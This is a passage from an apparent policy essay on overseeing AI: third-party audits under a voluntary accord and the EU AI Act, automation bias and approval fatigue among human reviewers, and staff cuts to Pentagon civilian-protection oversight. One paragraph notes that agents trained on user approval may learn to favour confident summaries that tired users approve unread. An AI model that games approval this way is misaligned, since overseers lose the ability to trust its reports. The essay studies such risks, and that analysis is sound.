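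Critics object that companies can still decide how much to disclose. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution), argues that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

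Some of the critics sell audits themselves. Desai (2026), who runs an assessment firm that offers AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks and then let customers mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

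Both writers would probably gain business from stricter rules, but prices in Gujarat support the worry about undercutting, since an audit there cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Neither disclosure nor accreditation would have stopped the plants from choosing their auditors, and Gujarat's auditors reported what the plants wanted even though they were already certified.

### What binding rules require

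Some laws already require outside checks of AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a *conformity assessment* establishes whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. In some cases the assessment must be carried out by a *notified body*, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved for the work. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers select job candidates.

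| Scheme | Who must have an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Access guaranteed | After a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | The company | None specified | A board committee ensures a fix | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Providers that have not fully applied recognised technical standards | The provider, from approved bodies, or a public authority for police and immigration systems | Training and test data, and the model if other means fail | No certificate, so no lawful sale | 2 December 2027 |
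| EU AI Act, AI in products such as medical devices | Makers of products that already need outside certification | The manufacturer, from approved bodies | The same | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use the software to hire or promote | The employer | None specified | The employer publishes the results but may keep using the software | July 2023 |

The EU requires outside checks on fewer AI systems than people often assume. The provider of software that helps decide who receives public benefits may carry out the conformity assessment itself. If the benefits agency were in Europe, its contractor could therefore assess its own work, and no notified body would have to examine the system.

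Where a notified body is involved, it can refuse a certificate or later suspend one. The Act requires it to be independent of the provider and bars it from consultancy work that would compromise that independence. A provider can't apply to several bodies at once and choose the most favourable decision, but it can take its next product to a different body, so a strict body still risks losing business. The Act removes that risk only for systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, and by EU institutions, where a public authority acts as the notified body.

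Legislatures could also regulate auditors more closely. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about their conduct. A public record of complaints would raise the chance that someone exposes a false report, although clients would still choose among the enrolled auditors.

### Evaluators inside the company

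An honest auditor also needs access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who works inside the company can watch a decision develop, while an ordinary auditor sees only the documents the company prepared for the visit. If engineers dropped a safety test to meet a release date the next day, an embedded evaluator might hear about it in time to object. But seeing those engineers every day might also make her less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own experiment gives some grounds for optimism, since auditors responded strongly when the incentives changed.

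An evaluator embedded in a company would need more protection than one who only visits. Someone outside the company should pay her salary and decide when she leaves. She should be able to report a serious problem to a regulator without asking permission, and she should move on after a few years. If the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the safeguard remains at the company's discretion, even if the evaluator has unusually good access.

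Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which run from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such a scale would make it harder to pass off a short review as a thorough one. Desai describes a smaller step already on sale, a joint service from two standards organisations that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

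A high level of assurance would not by itself make an auditor independent, because an auditor with complete access may still report very little if it fears losing the client.

### Paperwork and liability

Audits can reward good paperwork instead of safe results. An auditor can confirm that the benefits agency has a written review procedure, a training record for every caseworker and minutes from its safety committee, while caseworkers approve suspensions in bulk. The accord is vulnerable to this problem because its auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and a control can work as intended without preventing much harm.

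Document-based checks can fail badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company knew in advance when auditors would visit, so it hid the silicone and showed them false records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers.

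New York's hiring law requires bias audits but lets each employer decide whether its software is covered. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers and found only 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or concluded that it didn't apply to them. An employer that gets a bad audit result has a reason to conclude that its software isn't covered.

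Some critics would therefore rely on liability. If a developer had to pay for the harm its system caused, it would have a reason to find precautions that work, including ones no auditor had thought of, and would gain nothing from good paperwork that failed to prevent an accident.

Liability also has gaps. A recipient who loses a $600 payment may never sue, and a public agency may be immune if she does. A company with $2 billion in assets can lose only that much even if it causes $10 billion of harm, so it has too little reason to prevent such harm. Audits are most useful where these gaps are widest, in rare disasters and in small harms spread over many people.

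An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to hire a strict auditor, which makes it a better client than the developer. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a riskier way to link audits and liability. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify AI systems, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but an injured person could lose part of her claim because a certifier was too lenient.

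The Gujarat audits partly answer the complaint about paperwork, because the auditors measured pollution instead of inspecting procedures, and a second team could repeat the measurements. AI auditors should likewise recheck a sample of decisions wherever possible. The factories cut pollution mainly where a bad result brought a severe penalty, so an accurate audit with no consequences might change very little.

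### A trial for AI

Nobody appears to have repeated the Gujarat experiment with AI. Assigned auditors might do better with AI too, but an AI audit involves more judgement than a pollution reading, so two honest auditors may disagree about whether a control works. Rechecks would then punish some auditors for reasonable disagreements.

Hospitals would be a good place to start, because many use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and their records later show who had it. An auditor would report how many cases the software missed, and a second team could recompute the figure from the same records. Researchers would randomly divide hospitals into four groups:

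| Group | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Random rechecks during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | The hospital | No |
| B | The hospital | Yes |
| C | A central fund | No |
| D | A central fund | Yes |

This would separate two parts of the reform that the Gujarat experiment had to test together. At the end, the second team would recheck every hospital without warning. If auditors wrongly passed the software in 29% of audits in group A and half that share in another group, the trial would need about 130 hospitals per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect as large as Gujarat's would take fewer than 40 per group. The researchers should also record whether hospitals fixed the software after a bad report, though a trial of this size probably couldn't detect a change in deaths.

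The same design would not work for the accord's six signatories, because six are too few to divide into groups. Instead, each new model could have two auditors, one chosen by the company and one assigned from outside. Both would have the same access, and neither would see the other's findings. An independent team would plant known faults in a test copy of the company's controls beforehand. If the assigned auditors reported many more of the faults than the chosen ones, the companies should lose the right to choose. If both missed most of them, the problem would be access or skill, which assigning the auditors would not fix.

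## When does human review change a decision?

An outside auditor usually finds a wrongful suspension after the recipient has gone without money. A caseworker can prevent it by reviewing the case before the suspension takes effect, which is why so many rules for high-stakes AI, including the benefits agency's, require a person to approve the final decision. Her review protects recipients only if she rejects some of the AI's recommendations, and rejects wrong ones more often than right ones.

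### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent recommends suspending a cleaner's benefits because the deposits in her bank account doubled in May. They doubled because her employer paid April's wages late. To catch the mistake, the caseworker needs evidence beyond the model's summary, in this case the payslips. The caseworker also needs time to open them and enough competence to know that late wages can look like a rise in income.

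She then needs the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system must not harm reviewers' careers, even when managers measure how many cases people close. Finally, she needs a way to settle the case other than approving it. If her screen offers only "approve" and "return to queue", a case she returns will come back tomorrow. A button that continues the payment and sends a question to the employer would give her that option.

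*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conditions by treating oversight as a search for warning signs. The search can fail because the sign is not on the screen, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. Even if she reads it correctly, she must be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. Separating these failures helps an agency choose a remedy. For example, training may help a caseworker who misreads payslips, but not one whose software never displays them.

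Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a diligent reviewer who never prevents an error adds nothing. They warn that such oversight can be worse than useless because it creates an illusion of control and leaves the reviewer to take the blame.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

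*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice may have been about twice as large.

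No group in the trial worked without AI. Some of the gap could therefore come from good advice helping one group, and the trial can't show whether physicians with ChatGPT do worse than physicians alone.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A product that erred in 30% of cases would probably never reach a hospital. A more accurate product would mislead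 readers less often, but they might also trust it more.

Whether reviewers reject an AI's suggestion also depends on how much effort rejecting it takes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably.

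The benefits agency probably has the same problem if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation. The agency could require a short reason for both. Caseworkers might soon paste in the same sentence every time, but refusing would no longer be the slower choice.

Reviewers also miss errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises tests of scientific peer reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training improved this only modestly. An agency that hides the model's recommendation to prevent automation bias may therefore find that caseworkers still miss many errors.

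In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. If caseworkers objected at the same overall rates and 5% of the agency's 10,000 daily recommendations were wrong, each day they would stop 220 wrongful suspensions, let 280 through, and object to 950 correct recommendations.

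The experts rarely revised their ratings after seeing the system's. This protected them when the system was wrong, but they also seldom benefited when it was right. Asking caseworkers to record a decision before they see the recommendation might have both effects.

The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). With a sample of 4,681, it tested an algorithm that supported workers in real time as they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. These workers still had to make the decision themselves, whereas the benefits caseworker receives a finished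 decision to approve, which may invite less thought.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than reviewing a single prediction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a user who is trying to do her own work while the agent repeatedly asks permission to continue. Each request may depend on a long plan, earlier actions and output from several tools, all arriving faster than she can read them. She develops *approval fatigue* and stops paying close attention to what she approves. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

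Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also erodes the skills that review requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. As automation takes over routine cases, operators get less practice but must still handle the rare cases the machine can't. Developers may make the problem worse by training agents on user approval. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading further, training will favour confident summaries.

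Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated AI that reliable, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour.

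Their second reply is convincing, since no interface can give a caseworker more hours. The first rests on weaker evidence, drawn partly from users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is very different from supervising an agent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides better evidence of lost skill. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

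Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) said that operators review an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful. That is partly rational, because a reliable agent needs less checking. But an operator who relaxes after 500 good results may not notice when a software update makes the agent worse.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving. Many of these measures work even when the reviewer doesn't realise that her attention has slipped. They also take staff time.

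### Twenty seconds a case

The best-known account of very fast review is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine about Israeli targeting in Gaza. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants, at one stage as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. According to the sources, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew from a manual sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

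The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not published its review logs. But the two accounts may not conflict on the speed of review, because the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules require.

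If the officers are right, lack of time was only part of the problem. Checking a target's sex can reveal a mistake when the system has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male civilian whose pattern of phone calls resembles a militant's. An officer who had ten minutes but still checked only the target's sex would have approved nearly all the same targets.

Caseworkers at the benefits agency could drift to the same speed without anyone ordering it.

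| Time per case | Hours to review 10,000 cases | Reviewers working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 56 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | 209 |

Employing seven reviewers instead of 209 saves about $14 million a year, at an illustrative $70,000 a post. The larger team would need about 240 people if each reviewed for only seven hours. With either team, the log contains 10,000 recommendations and a caseworker's decision on each.

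This helps explain why an agency can keep requiring formal review after caseworkers no longer have time to do it properly. To abolish the caseworker's signature, the agency would have to change its rule openly and defend suspensions that no person had approved. But managers can shorten each review without announcing it, by leaving vacancies open or raising the daily quota, and they can still blame the caseworker who signed when a suspension turns out to be wrong.

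Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call this kind of shortfall the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Their paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, is about companies that use AI to develop AI, but the term is useful here too. They distinguish both amounts from capacity, the oversight an organisation could provide. Suppose the benefits agency needs 1,667 hours of review a day and its 120 caseworkers could provide 960. If they clear the queue at 20 seconds a case and spend the rest of the day on other work, the agency gets 56 hours. Hiring 89 more people would close the gap only if managers also gave all the caseworkers time to read the cases.

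### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design must enable those people to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For software that helps decide who receives benefits, these duties now apply from December 2027.

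Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users of such systems.

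A second reviewer may also add less than the rule suggests. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Two officers who see the same highlighted face and the same match score can also easily make the same mistake.

Compliance with Article 14 is hard to test because the article sets neither a minimum review time nor a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An inspector could confirm that the benefits agency's software has a stop button and that its manual covers automation bias, even while caseworkers spend only 20 seconds on each case. The inspector would learn little more from training records, since bad advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their course. The provider might also have designed the system well and the agency staffed it badly. Gaube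 and colleagues note that the legal criteria are difficult to turn into measures and that standard evaluation methods may not suit such a mixture of software, people and workplace.

Requiring a fixed number of minutes per review would be crude, because a caseworker may need 30 seconds to confirm that a recipient has died and an hour to understand a self-employed driver's accounts. A regulator could instead ask each deployer to show how many known errors its reviewers catch under normal workloads, and let the deployer decide how to achieve that result.

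### Every case, a sample or the exceptions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person *in the loop*, who approves each decision, from one *on the loop*, who intervenes in exceptions, and one *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For the benefits agency, the choice might look like this, at ten minutes a case:

| What caseworkers read | Cases a day | Reviewers | What they can miss |
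|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | 209 | Errors they approve through fatigue or trust in the model |
| A random 2% | 200 | 5 | Nearly all individual errors, though they can estimate the error rate |
| The 5% that software flags | 500 | 11 | Errors that look ordinary to the software |
| Flagged cases and a random 2% | 700 | 15 | Most errors that look ordinary, though the sample shows how common they are |

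*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates review by exception in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. If either rate falls to 60%, the share fixed drops to 48%, so weak review does as much harm as weak detection. With either rate at 60%, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review raised that to 24 or 25, because ordinary reviewers can find errors in cases the software never flagged. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases brought just 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when ordinary review was added.

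These results come from a simulation, and its 80% correction rate may be optimistic. But a flag alerts a reviewer to a possible error, which should make her task easier than finding one in a finished recommendation.

Fifteen people reading 700 cases properly would probably prevent more wrongful suspensions than seven people approving 10,000. But the agency's current rule promises every recipient a review, and the agency would have to admit that nobody reads the other 9,300 cases. It could partly make up for this by giving a full review to anyone who objects during the notice period. Recipients often know about errors that the software can't detect, such as wages that arrived late. But people who are ill or can't read the letter may not object, so the agency would still need the random sample.

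Software could also take over part of each review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test on 72 student research projects in which AI agents reliably caught technical and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. At the agency, a program could check dates and sums, so the caseworker could spend her ten minutes judging whether the explanation makes sense.

### How good is the review?

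A low refusal rate can mean that the model is accurate or that the caseworkers have stopped reading. Review times are also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but they acknowledge that people may start changing how they work to satisfy the measure. For example, a caseworker with a ten-minute target can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

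The agency could test more directly whether caseworkers are paying attention by planting known errors among the real cases. As in the tests of the guard, it would use fictitious recipients, give the model's recommendations for them a hidden fault, and count how many the caseworkers refuse. Planted errors have to be rare, since a caseworker who expects one every hour will read more suspiciously than usual. At ten minutes a case, she reads 48 a day, so if 1% of them are plants, she sees about one every two days. Estimating her catch rate to within ten percentage points takes nearly 100 plants, or most of a working year. A team reviewing all 10,000 cases would see that many in a day. The method is therefore much better for measuring teams than individuals, which also makes it less useful for the workplace surveillance that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

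Chan and colleagues propose a complementary measure that uses real errors. An organisation would record what kind of review each output received and, for each defect that later emerged, how serious it was and when someone found it. The agency could then compare suspensions that caseworkers approved quickly with those they read at length. Caseworkers probably spend longer on difficult cases, though, so the long reviews could look worse than they are.

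Nobody seems to have measured how the share of errors caught changes with the time an agency allows for each review. A trial could use copies of 6,000 closed cases in which later investigation had established the right answer, including 300 where the model had been wrong. Researchers would randomly assign the cases to daily quotas that allowed 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes per case. With 100 wrong recommendations at each speed, the trial could usually distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 50%. Caseworkers might try harder because they knew it was a trial, so researchers should also plant errors in the ordinary queue and compare the results. If caseworkers caught nearly as many errors in two minutes as in ten, the agency could offer everyone a real review with 42 caseworkers. If they caught few errors even in ten minutes, the agency should improve the evidence on the screen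 before hiring the other 167.

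## How can oversight survive the loss of its staff?

A review requirement can remain in force but fail because nobody is left to carry out the reviews. A caseworker, for example, can stop a wrongful suspension of benefits only while the agency employs her. Something close to this happened to the Pentagon's programme for protecting civilians, as the DoD Inspector General (2026) recorded in a report published in May.

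### Two laws and a plan

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. A year later the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce such mistakes, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025.

Two laws support this work. One, for the 2019 fiscal year, requires a senior civilian official to "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" a policy on civilian casualties. The policy must cover, among other things, how the military investigates reports of harm and shares lessons, and how the public can submit allegations. The other, for the 2023 fiscal year, requires the defence secretary to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the military's commands. Specialists in the commands map where civilians live and work, and "red teams" question whether a target is what the analysts think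 it is.

The inspector general found that by February 2025 seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete, although an appendix to the same report lists six and five. The label "mostly complete" was generous, because an action could receive it if more than half of the offices responsible were on track, even if they were late and none had finished. Still, the Pentagon had issued the required policy, opened the centre and rewritten much of its targeting and planning doctrine. A database of civilian harm was due to open in October 2025, though testers had found it unusable.

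The programme had problems before the cuts. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle who was responsible for each action. Some of the plan would probably have finished late even with full funding.

### Cuts without a decision

In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolish the centre or shrink it drastically. The Army also proposed abolishing the action plan and the policy. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, and in June its budget proposal cut the programme's funding and posts. As of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on the February proposals.

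The programme's steering committee stopped meeting anyway, and the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors. One command had largely given up its civilian protection staff and duties by March 2025, a month after the proposals. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. By July the inspector general had rated all 11 objectives at risk, and the Pentagon did not fully meet any of them by the deadline.

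Closing the centre openly would have contradicted a statute, giving Congress and the courts something definite to challenge. While the proposal remained undecided, they had much less to challenge, but every office that heard about it had a sensible reason to stop spending. The laws protected the centre's existence and the policy's text, but keeping the staff who did the work was discretionary.

The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff provide the commands with sample guidance and training, and that the policy office write a plan for complying with both laws that includes the staff needed. Both recommendations were unresolved when the report came out. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had replied that the Pentagon already complied because it had appointed the senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and wanted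 the centre and the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House hearing in May that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that some of the disruption came from restructuring rather than an effort to scrap the programme, Army Times reported.

The inspector general answered that the first law requires the official to oversee a policy with specified contents, and that the second gives the centre specific tasks. This reading is more natural, because Congress would have little reason to list the centre's duties if employing someone there were enough. But the inspector general's report concluded only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, whose author works for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, overstates this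 as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law. Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the centre until he was forced out, called the report a whitewash in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

### How many people left?

Published figures for the cuts range from 78% to 90%, mainly because they count different groups. The Intercept obtained the centre's annual report before its release (*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). That report covers only the centre, while Just Security and ProPublica also give totals for the whole Pentagon.

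| Group counted | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The centre, including troops and contractors | 40 | 9 |
| Staff hired for the programme across the Pentagon | More than 160 | About 10% of that |
| Everyone assigned to the programme across the Pentagon | About 200 | About 10% of that |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, before "a handful" of posts were refilled |

Some accounts say the centre has seven people, which matches its number of civilian employees without the two members of the military. A 90% cut across the Pentagon would leave 16 to 20 people, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) also reports fewer than 20. If nine of them work at the centre, only 7 to 11 remain elsewhere, where there had been 120 to 160. That is a cut of about 93%, so the commands that plan and carry out strikes lost a larger share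 of their oversight staff than the centre did.

The effects showed when reports of harm came in. The first law requires a public way to submit allegations, but when the monitoring group Airwars tried to report casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it learned that the responsible command had no way to receive them. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the centre. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told senators that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals in Iran. Five days later he told the House that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports and had connected only one, at a school in Minab, to a US strike. With a database and a full team, the military might have reached the same conclusion, but it could have started assessing the reports without a senator's question to prompt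 it.

### What is known about Minab

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit that school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account depends on what officials involved in it chose to tell the Los Angeles Times anonymously.

They described an accumulation of failures. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database. The administration then demanded a very large opening assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left less time to check each one. Some personnel at Central Command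 relied too heavily on the AI in Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

No civilian protection team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so the target could move forward without one. The officials blamed the missing review on both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. They did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the target, and former programme staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented casualties in Iran. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that either the cuts or the AI caused the strike.

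United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon says its investigation is still under way. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

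### The assistant that saved 97% of the time

While it was losing staff, the centre built a prototype AI assistant by connecting its civilian protection data to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform. According to the centre's annual report, the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army training exercise.

That measures only speed. It doesn't show whether the faster assessments were as accurate, whether a commander changed any plan because of them, or how the assistant would perform on a real country with missing and contradictory records. The centre was also reporting on its own product. At Minab, the relevant observation was in a disconnected system, and an assistant without access to that system could have produced the wrong answer in 18 minutes instead of ten hours.

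To test the assistant properly, researchers could take 200 past targets whose real use later became clear, including 40 that turned out to be schools, clinics or homes. Analysts would assess half the targets with the assistant and half without it, using only the records available at the time. For each method, researchers would then count how many civilian sites the analysts identified and how many military sites they wrongly marked as civilian.

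### The civilian agencies

Civilian overseers of AI lost staff in 2025 too. That February, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal employees who were still on probation, mostly because they had joined recently. The dismissals hit AI teams especially hard because those teams tended to be new. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had formed its office for automated driving in 2023 and staffed it largely with recent hires, several of whom lost their jobs. By the middle of the year, the press reported that the agency as a whole was expected to lose more than a quarter of its staff.

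The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices that use AI, dismissed device reviewers in the same round, including about 20 people in the office responsible for brain implants. Within about a week, it asked many of the reviewers to return. Manufacturers' fees paid for many of these jobs, so the dismissals saved taxpayers little. The industry had also complained that its products would be delayed.

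The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In early 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, its staff expected deep cuts. It survived, but in June the Commerce Department renamed it and put more emphasis on American competitiveness. The department could do this alone because it had created the institute itself, without a statute.

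The EU AI Office grew instead. The European Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and was still recruiting, though that total includes people who promote AI as well as people who supervise it. The office's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, so it could keep growing and still have too few people for its work.

These figures may have changed during 2026, but the contrast between the two American regulators suggests why some posts are easier to cut. Many medical devices cannot go on sale until the FDA has reviewed them, so manufacturers suffer when reviewers leave. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they can sell a new model however few people the safety regulator employs. The two agencies also differ in fees and lobbying, so comparing them can't prove that this explains the cuts, but meat inspection shows the same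 mechanism more clearly.

### A minimum crew

A *staffing floor* is the minimum number of qualified people the law requires for an activity to proceed. US nuclear power plants have one. A licensed senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and a licensed operator must be at the controls of each fuelled reactor at all times. Each shift also has a minimum crew. If someone falls ill, a plant can typically run one person short for up to two hours while it finds a replacement.

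Under the rule, power companies do not have the choice that the Pentagon's commands had. A company that cuts operators to save money cannot quietly run its reactor without them, and it loses the reactor's income if it shuts the reactor down.

But people can meet a staffing minimum without doing the job. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. It stayed shut for about two years. The roster had looked adequate, and the staffing requirement became effective again only because a regulator could investigate and close the plant.

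The law on the Pentagon's centre sets no minimum staff, so Colby could present a much smaller staff as compliance. Just Security proposes that Congress require a designated official at every operational command. That would help the commands that lost their whole teams, but Central Command would have met the requirement with the one person it kept. The nuclear rules avoid this problem by raising the minimum with the number of reactors. A military minimum could rise with the number of planned strikes, and the benefits agency could require one reviewer for every 48 suspensions a day, the number a person can review in eight hours at ten minutes each.

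The inspector general found that 14 parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring and training qualified people even when they had money for the posts. A strict staffing floor that took effect at once would have halted their work because of slow hiring. The floor should therefore allow time to recruit, or start low and rise on fixed dates.

### No inspector, no permission

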